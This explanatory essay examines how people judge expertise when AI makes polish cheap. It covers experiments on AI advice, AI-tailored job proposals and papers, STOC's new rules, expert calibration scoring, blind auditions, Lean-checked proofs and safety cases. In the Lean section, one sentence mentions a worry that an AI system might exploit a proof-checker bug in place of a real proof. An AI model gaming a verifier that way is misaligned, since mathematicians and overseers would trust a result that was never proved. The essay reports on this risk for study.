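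To do better than accepting every answer, users need something that lowers their belief in wrong answers more than in right ones. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports an experiment with 419 people in which a warning about false content in AI-generated text came close to doing this. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of answers with minor or major fabrications but had no significant effect on that of genuine answers. Presumably it made people read more carefully, and careful readers could notice some of the fabrications. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not help on its own, so whether a warning helps may depend on how easily readers can spot the falsehoods.

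### An answer within reach

An AI system can influence people simply by giving them an answer when they would otherwise have had none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

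The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, participants could consult it live, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments used recorded wrong answers. Participants chose whether to ask for the AI's answer, except in the last experiment, where it appeared automatically.

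In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
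| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". If they had only used the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, the share of correct answers would have stayed about the same. Instead, it fell by 17 to 20 percentage points among people who weren't paid for accuracy, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

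Participants also felt much more confident with AI. In the third experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. For paid participants, the averages were 38 and 74.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's answer less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the third experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth), and those with access to AI got 5 to 7 percentage points more answers right. They also declined to answer about 6 points more often in the last two experiments, where every question came with a reminder of the payments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" when AI was available, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

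Under these payment rules, it makes sense to answer only if you are more than 50% sure. Going by the table, people with access to AI lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions and people without it lost 3 to 8 cents, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the AI can't have been sensible, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and it is only fair to judge their decisions by what they could know. Confidence of 76% would be reasonable for someone who had found chatbots right about three quarters of the time, and at that level answering is worthwhile. Marcoccia and colleagues also report that newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often got five of the six questions right. People used to such models had some reason to expect good advice.

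The experiments also don't show that people followed the AI because of how it sounded. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough, but they didn't vary the wording. To test this, they would have needed a group that got the same wrong answers in hesitant or clumsy wording. To find out whether people respond differently to AI, they would also have needed a group that got the answers from a person or a search engine. Participants may also have trusted the tool because the researchers had built it into the survey.

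The results are weak evidence about how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, where most questions haven't been picked by researchers to make a model fail. They also come from only six questions about films, with a few cents at stake, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked for the answers elsewhere. The researchers say nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. If they do, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time would greatly improve their scores on a quiz like this one, but they would repeat most of its mistakes as confidently as its correct answers.

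## What does polish tell a judge once anyone can produce it at almost no cost?

People can also put their own names to text an AI system wrote, so a job applicant or a scientist can now send polished prose without the skill or time it used to require. The employer or editor who reads it has to decide how much weight to give the polish.

### Why a costly signal works

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when an employer can learn something about applicants from a choice they make, such as getting a degree. A degree can identify able people even if it taught them nothing useful, as long as getting one takes less able people more time, effort or money.

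The same reasoning applies to a polished job application. Suppose applicants gain 3 if the employer takes them for able workers, and that polishing an application costs an able writer 1 in time and effort and a weak writer 5:

| Cost of polish | Able writer's gain from polishing | Weak writer's gain from polishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for able writers, 5 for weak ones | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| 0.1 for both | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 |

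In the first row, only able writers send polished applications, so the employer can safely treat polish as a sign of ability. In the second row, everyone sends one, so the employer can't use polish to judge ability, just as a confident tone was uninformative when competent and incompetent experts used it equally often. Applicants still can't safely stop polishing, because a plain application might now look like a bad sign.

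Polish distinguishes strong writers from weak ones only if the reward for it lies between their two costs. If the costs were 0.1 and 0.5, polishing would still cost weak writers five times as much, but they would do it because they would gain 2.5. The example also assumes that people who write easily are good at the job, which isn't always true.

### Tailored job applications

*AI and hiring* (Hempton, 2026) describes a rule used at Bronte, a financial firm that Hempton founded with friends. Bronte interviewed everyone with a reasonable claim to a job who had personalised their CV to the firm in any way. The rule worked as a filter only while personalising a CV took some trouble.

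Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to a similar cue on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short digital jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications they received between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application had a price and a short written proposal. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool for writing proposals with one click.

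A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the particular job. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. In a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
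| Price cut with the same effect as one extra point | about $9 | about $3 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish per extra point, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | 0.0 percentage points |

The third row isn't in the paper but follows from its estimates. It shows a steeper fall than the second row does because the scores became more spread out. So employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer helped them predict who would do the job well.

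The cue worked before even though workers spent an average of only 1.5 minutes reading a job post and writing a proposal. Even that little work could put some people off, because an application brought in less than $4 on average, given 29 applicants for the average job and an average winning bid of $113.

In 2024, workers who had spent longer on their applications were still more likely to finish with five stars, but employers couldn't see how long anyone had taken. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9, far above the old average. Among these, the ones that took longer tended to score lower, perhaps because more careful workers cut or rewrote parts of a draft that already scored highly.

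Employers still paid extra for tailoring in 2024, although it had apparently stopped predicting good work. They may have been slow to adjust. But the table's last row rests on only 1,659 hires for 2024, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so tailoring could still have predicted good work to some extent. The row also leaves out everyone the employers rejected. An employer who hired someone despite a generic proposal may have seen another good reason to, which would make proposals look less informative than they are.

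AI writing wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, which left employers less time for each. Still, the timing suggests that AI played a role. The same workers' scores jumped when the site introduced its tool, and the effect of a high score on hiring fell after ChatGPT's release and again after the tool's.

Galdin and Silbert then used pre-ChatGPT data to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This was partly because more able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out once employers chose mainly on price. Employers' overall gain from hiring hardly changed, because they paid less for less able workers. These figures probably overstate the damage so far, since real employers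 were still responding to proposals in 2024 and can also message applicants before choosing one.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

Editors and reviewers may also treat good writing as a sign of careful research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still is. They collected 2.1 million papers that scientists posted online between 2018 and June 2024, usually before peer review. To find the AI-assisted ones, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts, then looked for newer abstracts whose wording resembled the rewrites.

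Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of writing by sentence and word length. As a proxy for quality, they checked which of the papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers, which were more complex on average. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It also appeared when they measured promotional language instead of complexity. The main text gives the direction of these relationships but not their size.

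Spence's argument implies that a cue will stop working when it becomes easy to produce, but not that it will reverse. The reversal may have occurred because scientists who care about a paper edit the AI draft and make it plainer, so the most complex AI-assisted papers come from those who edited least. That would fit the pattern among freelancers who used the site's tool. Alternatively, reviewers may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked the papers down for it.

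The second explanation points to a weakness in the method. Reviewers could see the prose when they decided what to publish, just as the music juries could see the pianists. We therefore can't tell from the reviewers' decisions whether complex writing in the older style of paper went with better research or only impressed them. Oppenheimer's readers weren't impressed by long words, but scientists may expect them in a technical paper.

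Kusumegi and colleagues call their detection method imperfect and say that their study doesn't establish causes. The method examines only abstracts and will miss authors who heavily edit the AI's text. If those authors also do better research, their absence from the AI-assisted group would make AI-assisted writing look like a worse sign of research quality than it is. The data also predate the models of the past two years, which can help with the research as well as the wording.

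### An unfair price

The old cost of polish also kept out some able people. A good chemist who writes English as a second language may find a polished paper or application as costly as a weak chemist does. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 40 are able and fluent, 20 are able but write poorly, and 40 are weak. Polish costs the first group 1 and the other two 5, for a reward of 3. This table shows the chance of being able that a sensible employer would assign to each:

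| Applicant | When polish is costly | When polish is nearly free |
|---|---|---|
| Able and fluent | 100% | 60% |
| Able but writes poorly | 33% | 60% |
| Weak | 33% | 60% |

When anyone can easily produce polished writing, able people who write poorly are no longer penalized for it. But weak applicants benefit just as much, and able applicants who write well lose the advantage their writing gave them. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many able people were excluded for poor writing and whether the employer has another way to find them.

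The penalty for non-native English seems to be real in science, though its size is uncertain. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which reviewers gave the same scientific content lower ratings when the English seemed non-native. The experiment tested only abstracts, and its result was preliminary. Even after allowing for other differences between papers, Saposnik and colleagues found in 2014 that the medical journal *Stroke* was less likely to accept submissions from non-English-speaking countries. That gap could still reflect unmeasured differences in the research.

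Scientists who face this penalty do seem to make more use of AI. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) cites research by Lin and Zhu that found significantly more AI-assisted writing among non-native English speakers. Kusumegi and colleagues also estimated how much more authors posted after they began using AI, compared with similar authors who didn't:

| Where they posted | Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions | Authors with white-sounding names in English-speaking countries |
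|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | +38% | +24% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | +89% | +40% |
| SSRN (mainly social science and law) | +89% | +46% |

We would expect this if writing in English had been holding people back. But names are a crude guide to first language, and the method can detect that an author has started using AI only when they post a paper, which may exaggerate the increase for everyone. The figures also count papers, so they don't show that able authors are now judged more fairly. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) adds that access to the best tools is unequal, which could give those who have it a new advantage.

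On Freelancer.com there may have been less of a penalty to remove. Before ChatGPT, employers there paid for tailoring but not detectably for a proposal's general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone. However, Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that other researchers have found evidence against the signalling account in similar markets, including an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which algorithmic help with writing CVs led to more hiring. If employers are mainly trying to understand what an applicant can do, clearer writing helps both the employer and the applicant.

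The penalty could also return in another form. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can't rely on the writing may turn to the author's reputation and institution. The mock jurors in the PCB trial seem to have done something similar when they couldn't follow the professor's jargon.

### A conference changes its rules

STOC is a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how fast. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problems or why they matter. So even a correct and important paper, not just a polished one, can now be weak evidence of the submitter's ability.

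STOC's 99-member committee says it is changing the rules for 2027 because it can't discuss papers properly if there are too many, expects more mediocre ones, and doesn't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. Each author may therefore appear on at most five submissions, compared with 25 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how.

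STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee guessed that it would receive 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665, about twice the old number, though reviewers may face fewer because the conference treats papers without a video as withdrawn. The cap didn't prevent this increase. It limits how many papers each person can submit but not how many people submit, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

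Disclosing AI use is a weak remedy on its own, because a misleading statement is as easy to write as an honest one. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects people to word their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once universities use them to judge candidates. Fortnow adds that many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated.

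### Does a video test understanding?

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute talk covering the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. An author must give the talk on camera, but AI may help prepare the slides. Someone who worked out the proof can do this in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't understand it must either learn it or read out an AI-written explanation.

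Bluffing is still fairly easy with the second option, a video, because a recording allows retakes and nobody can interrupt with a question. The video should discourage people from submitting papers they can't be bothered to read, but it is less likely to catch someone who has rehearsed a good script. Live questions are harder to prepare for. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *AI代写论文露馅？* that an editor of the machine learning journal TMLR asked authors basic questions about their own papers, such as what a symbol meant, and that they couldn't answer.

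STOC's reviewers are better placed than a jury, because many of them can tell whether a speaker has identified the difficult step. The instructions say that production quality won't count, but they allow a reviewer to reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Such a reviewer has only the talk to go on, and a nervous expert may come across worse than a fluent bluffer. People also tend to forgive overconfidence more readily in someone's manner than in their words.

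In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a video for STOC 2026, with animations and appearances by collaborators, and argues that a paper worth reading deserves a good video. The video was for the public, not reviewers. If people who write good papers generally put in this much work, a polished video is a fair sign of a good paper, at least until AI makes animations as easy to produce as prose.

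The video may also bring back part of the penalty for weak English that AI writing tools had reduced. An author can have a chatbot correct the English in a paper, but still has to speak for 20 minutes on camera. The evidence that a foreign accent makes a speaker less believable is mixed, but reviewers could easily mistake a hesitant talk in a second language for a lack of understanding. STOC describes its rules as experiments, and it could test this one by asking some reviewers to score a paper before and after watching the video. If scores fell mainly for authors who were less fluent in English, and those authors could answer questions about their proofs in writing, the video would be leading reviewers to judge fluency rather than understanding.

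## What can a judge use instead of these cues?

To avoid mistaking fluency for understanding, a judge can look up how an adviser's past answers turned out, ask test questions, hide the misleading cue, or check the work itself. These methods differ in what the judge has to know.

### Scored track records

If an adviser states probabilities, a judge can score them once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap used earlier to compare two stock advisers. The careful adviser there, who was right 70% of the time and always said 70%, scored 0.21, where lower is better. A bold adviser who is right just as often but always says 95% does worse:

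bold adviser: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27

Even saying 50% every time would give a better score (0.25). For an adviser who is right with probability *p* and always states a confidence of *q*, the average score has two parts:

Brier score = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part shrinks as the adviser's accuracy rises above 50%. The second is a penalty for misstating confidence, which an adviser can avoid only by stating the true figure, so bluffing never improves the score. But an adviser who knows more can still score better despite the penalty. One who always says 95% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.18, which beats the careful adviser. A client who looked only for good calibration would choose the adviser with the worse score.

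With a written record, the client can also correct for the bold adviser's overconfidence by reading every "95%" as 70%. This is easy on paper, but people were poor at doing it in their heads, even with feedback.

The drawback is the number of answers a judge needs. Suppose one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if they are equally good, the judge needs roughly:

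answers from each adviser = 7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 290

The advisers must also face equally hard questions, since anyone can score well by forecasting only safe bets. If both answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, a judge needs fewer questions to compare them. About 155 are enough if one adviser is right and the other wrong on only 20% of them. Even so, few human experts give that many checkable answers.

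A judge needs far fewer answers to detect a badly overconfident adviser than to tell which of two decent advisers is better. If an adviser says they are 95% sure of each of 20 answers and gets only 14 right, the judge can already be suspicious, because an adviser who deserved that confidence would get 14 or fewer right only about 3 times in 10,000.

### Test questions

An expert witness may have no record on the kind of question before the court. A judge can create one by asking questions with known answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes a method for this that Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. A panel of experts answers the real questions and some test questions, often about ten, from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts know them or soon will.

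Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food poisoning that asked experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Each expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The answer was 200.

The analysts then calculate two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. In a simplified version that counts only misses, an expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth on four questions out of ten scores 0.013. The second, the information score, is higher when the ranges are narrower. Without it, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges.

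An expert's weight in the final answer is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Suppose one expert scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1.5 for information, and another scores 0.013 and 3. If both pass the cut-off, the first gets 94% of the weight, even though the second gave more precise answers.

Most experts do badly on these tests. In 49 studies since 2006, about three quarters of the 530 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Cooke and his co-authors used some of the test questions to weight the experts and the rest to score the panels. The weighted panel beat a simple average of the experts' probabilities in 42 of the 49 studies.

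They also say that the method makes single-number predictions 65% better than averaging the experts' middle estimates. The errors from averaging were 1.65 times as large, so the method's errors were 39% smaller. Most of this gain came from asking experts for ranges rather than from the test questions, since combining the ranges with equal weights already made the errors 32% smaller. Weights based on the test questions also make the panel's final ranges considerably narrower, with a modest loss of statistical accuracy.

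### Would the experts' standing do instead?

Finding good test questions takes a lot of work, and asking experts which of their colleagues they respect would be easier. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether this works with 123 experts in six workshops on subjects such as medicine, plant health and frog biology. The experts introduced themselves briefly, then predicted how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their field. They answered alone, then discussed the questions or at least saw one another's answers, and answered again.

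The experts agreed closely about who would do well. The correlation between their ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, and in some workshops the colleagues knew little more about them than what they had heard in a one-minute introduction. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop.

These ratings were a much weaker guide to accuracy. In the table, a positive correlation means that the better-regarded experts gave more accurate answers:

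| Workshop | Experts | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate experts is to test them. But the workshops were small, and most of the correlations are positive. The pooled correlation is about 0.19 before the discussion, with a margin of error from roughly 0 to 0.37, and almost the same afterwards. With so few questions, luck also affected the accuracy scores, which would make any real relation look weaker. So standing among colleagues may well be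 a valid cue, but it is a weak one, and the experts relied on it as if it were strong.

A judge who knows nothing about the subject can also average a panel's answers instead of ranking its members. The average of a group's answers after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the answers its most respected member had given beforehand. This comparison favors the group, because discussion made people more accurate in every workshop.

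### Does skill at test questions carry over?

A court or a government asks experts about things that nobody can yet look up. Colson and Cooke say that the true answers to these questions rarely become known, so researchers can seldom check whether weighting the experts improved the panel's answers. Instead, they usually set the weights using 80% of the test questions and score the panel on the other 20%. This shows whether skill on some test questions carries over to others, but not whether it carries over to the real questions.

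Ten questions may also be too few to measure skill. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. The weights can also depend heavily on which questions are used. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the analysts calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it.

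Cooke and colleagues answer part of this objection by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, shuffling should make no systematic difference, and the real panel's average statistical accuracy would be higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20 studies, so some experts are better than others at this kind of question.

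An experiment in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also provides some evidence that the tests measure expertise. Teachers at a technical training institution scored better on technical items than their students did. How far such skill extends depends on how closely the test resembles the real problem. Someone who is good at estimating last year's salmonella counts may also be good at estimating next year's, but this skill is little reason to trust their view of a new disease.

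AI systems can answer thousands of questions quickly, so a shortage of answers is less of a problem for them. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models. The weights could distinguish between models that were right equally often but assigned very different probabilities to the correct answer, and could identify unreliable panel members. A judge would still need questions that weren't in the models' training data.

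### Hiding the cue

A judge who can assess the substance may still be swayed by something else. In the 1970s and 1980s, most major American orchestras began to hold some audition rounds with the player behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, report that each player had a number instead of a name, and that some orchestras laid a carpet so the jury couldn't hear whether the player was wearing women's shoes. Where there was no carpet, a staff member might ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the footsteps himself.

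Goldin and Rouse collected audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 people and 588 rounds. Screens may have encouraged less experienced women to apply, which could distort a simple comparison of rounds with and without a screen, so Goldin and Rouse compared how the same musicians did under both conditions. They reported in a 1997 working paper that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50% and her chance of winning a final severalfold. In the published version, they estimated that screens could explain about a third of the rise in women's share of new hires.

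Critics later examined the statistics behind these famous figures. According to The Japan Times (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman couldn't work out how Goldin and Rouse had arrived at the 50% figure. Christina Hoff Sommers, as summarised by the American advocacy group Independent Women (2019), pointed out that women did worse behind the screen in the raw figures and that the estimated effect was reversed in semi-finals. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* argues that the data contain no statistically significant evidence that screens helped women.

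The raw figures are a poor objection, since Goldin and Rouse compared the same musicians with and without a screen to avoid the bias in those figures. But few musicians had auditioned both ways, so the results were imprecise. Goldin and Rouse warned of large margins of error and of one persistent effect in the opposite direction. The data are confidential, so other researchers can't easily settle the matter. Screens may well have helped women, but the 50% figure is too uncertain to rely on. Fang and O’Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, report that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after they introduced screens.

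A screen works only if the judges can assess what is left. An orchestra's players can hear whether someone plays well, but most participants in the experiments on piano competitions did no better than chance when they had only the sound. A juror who read the toxicologists' testimony instead of hearing it would not be swayed by their voices, but still couldn't tell whether PCBs had caused the cancer.

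Hiding a cue also discards any information it carried. If experts who sound sure are more often competent, a juror who can't hear their tone loses a useful clue. Adjusting chatbot rankings for style has the same drawback.

### Checking the work itself

Mathematicians can now have a computer check a proof, however it is written and whoever wrote it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so software can verify each one. Lean is the most popular system for this among mathematicians. Formal proofs used to take a lot of effort. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

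Polish became a weaker sign of ability once AI made it easy to produce. A formal proof is just as reliable when it is easy to write, because checking it doesn't depend on how much effort or skill the author needed.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second without a break would need more than six months to get through it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

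The certification rested on four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the statement Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several separately written proof checkers accepted the proof.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files passed, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an extra assumption.

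People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still compiles it. Nobody could prove this false version, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass every other check.

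Not every statement is as short and well known as that of the Riemann hypothesis. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, and an error in any of them could change the statement's meaning. Readers can also assume too much from the presence of Lean code. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

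The checking software could also have faults. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a spike of bugs in Lean's core and other proof checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had never seen one try without being told to. In response, Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Mathematicians ran this checker and several others on the Riemann proof, so a bug in one checker would not have been enough to let an error through.

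A successful check shows that a theorem is true but doesn't explain why. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof was already 265 pages long, and it still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses where the classical explanation was missing. A conference such as STOC, which wants speakers who understand their results, would therefore need other evidence that they do. Most claims also have no formal version, so no program can verify, for example, that PCBs caused a worker's cancer. But a user can sometimes check a chatbot's medical claim against its sources.

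### Signing off on safety

Experts sometimes have to approve a system before anyone knows whether it is safe. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel ignited by a hot pipe. The aircraft already had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The ministry had accepted it although many hazards were still unresolved.

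Charles Haddon-Cave led the official Nimrod Review, published in 2009. According to extracts in the London Review of Books, the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000, was "riddled with errors" and missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists faults he found in many of the ministry's other safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and a failure to concentrate on major hazards. A long, technical document can look thorough to someone who can't assess it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's description of "a yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety".

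Thirty good years were weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose a fleet has a catastrophic fire once every ten years on average. The chance that it will go 30 years without one is:

e^(−30/10) = 5%

So even a spotless 30-year record would only make it unlikely that the true rate was higher than about one fire a decade.

A reviewer of an AI system's safety argument is in a similar position. None of these researchers tested their methods on such arguments, so what follows is an inference from the other cases.

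A track record would be useful for common failures. By the same calculation, about 30,000 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in 10,000 uses, and a developer can often run that many. But the trials must resemble real use, and they provide little evidence about a rare disaster that depends on circumstances nobody has tried. The reviewer could also ask the developer's experts to give probabilities for test results before the tests are run, then calculate the experts' Brier scores.

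Test questions could be faults that a reviewer hides in a system. If a safety team finds only six of ten, it probably misses many similar faults. The usual objection applies strongly here, because the most dangerous faults may be unlike any that the reviewer thought to plant. It is also uncertain how well Cooke's weights would work here. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* points out that the evidence for such weights comes from estimates of quantities, and a safety argument often depends on the probability of an event.

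Removing the developer's name and putting every argument into the same plain format might reduce the influence of reputation and polish. As with the orchestras, this would help only reviewers who can assess the technical content, and they might well recognise the system anyway.

Formal proof could cover some parts of an AI system, such as whether a piece of software always enforces a particular access rule. It couldn't yet cover the whole argument that the system is safe, because nobody has a formal statement of "this system will not cause serious harm" that experts would accept as they accept Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. But a reviewer can do more modest checks, such as rerunning the developer's tests and asking what evidence the developer used to mark each listed hazard as resolved.

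Checks like these might have stopped the Nimrod safety case, since a reviewer doesn't need to understand fuel systems to count unresolved hazards. They would not have revealed a hazard missing from the list. Someone who knows the aircraft well would have to look for that.
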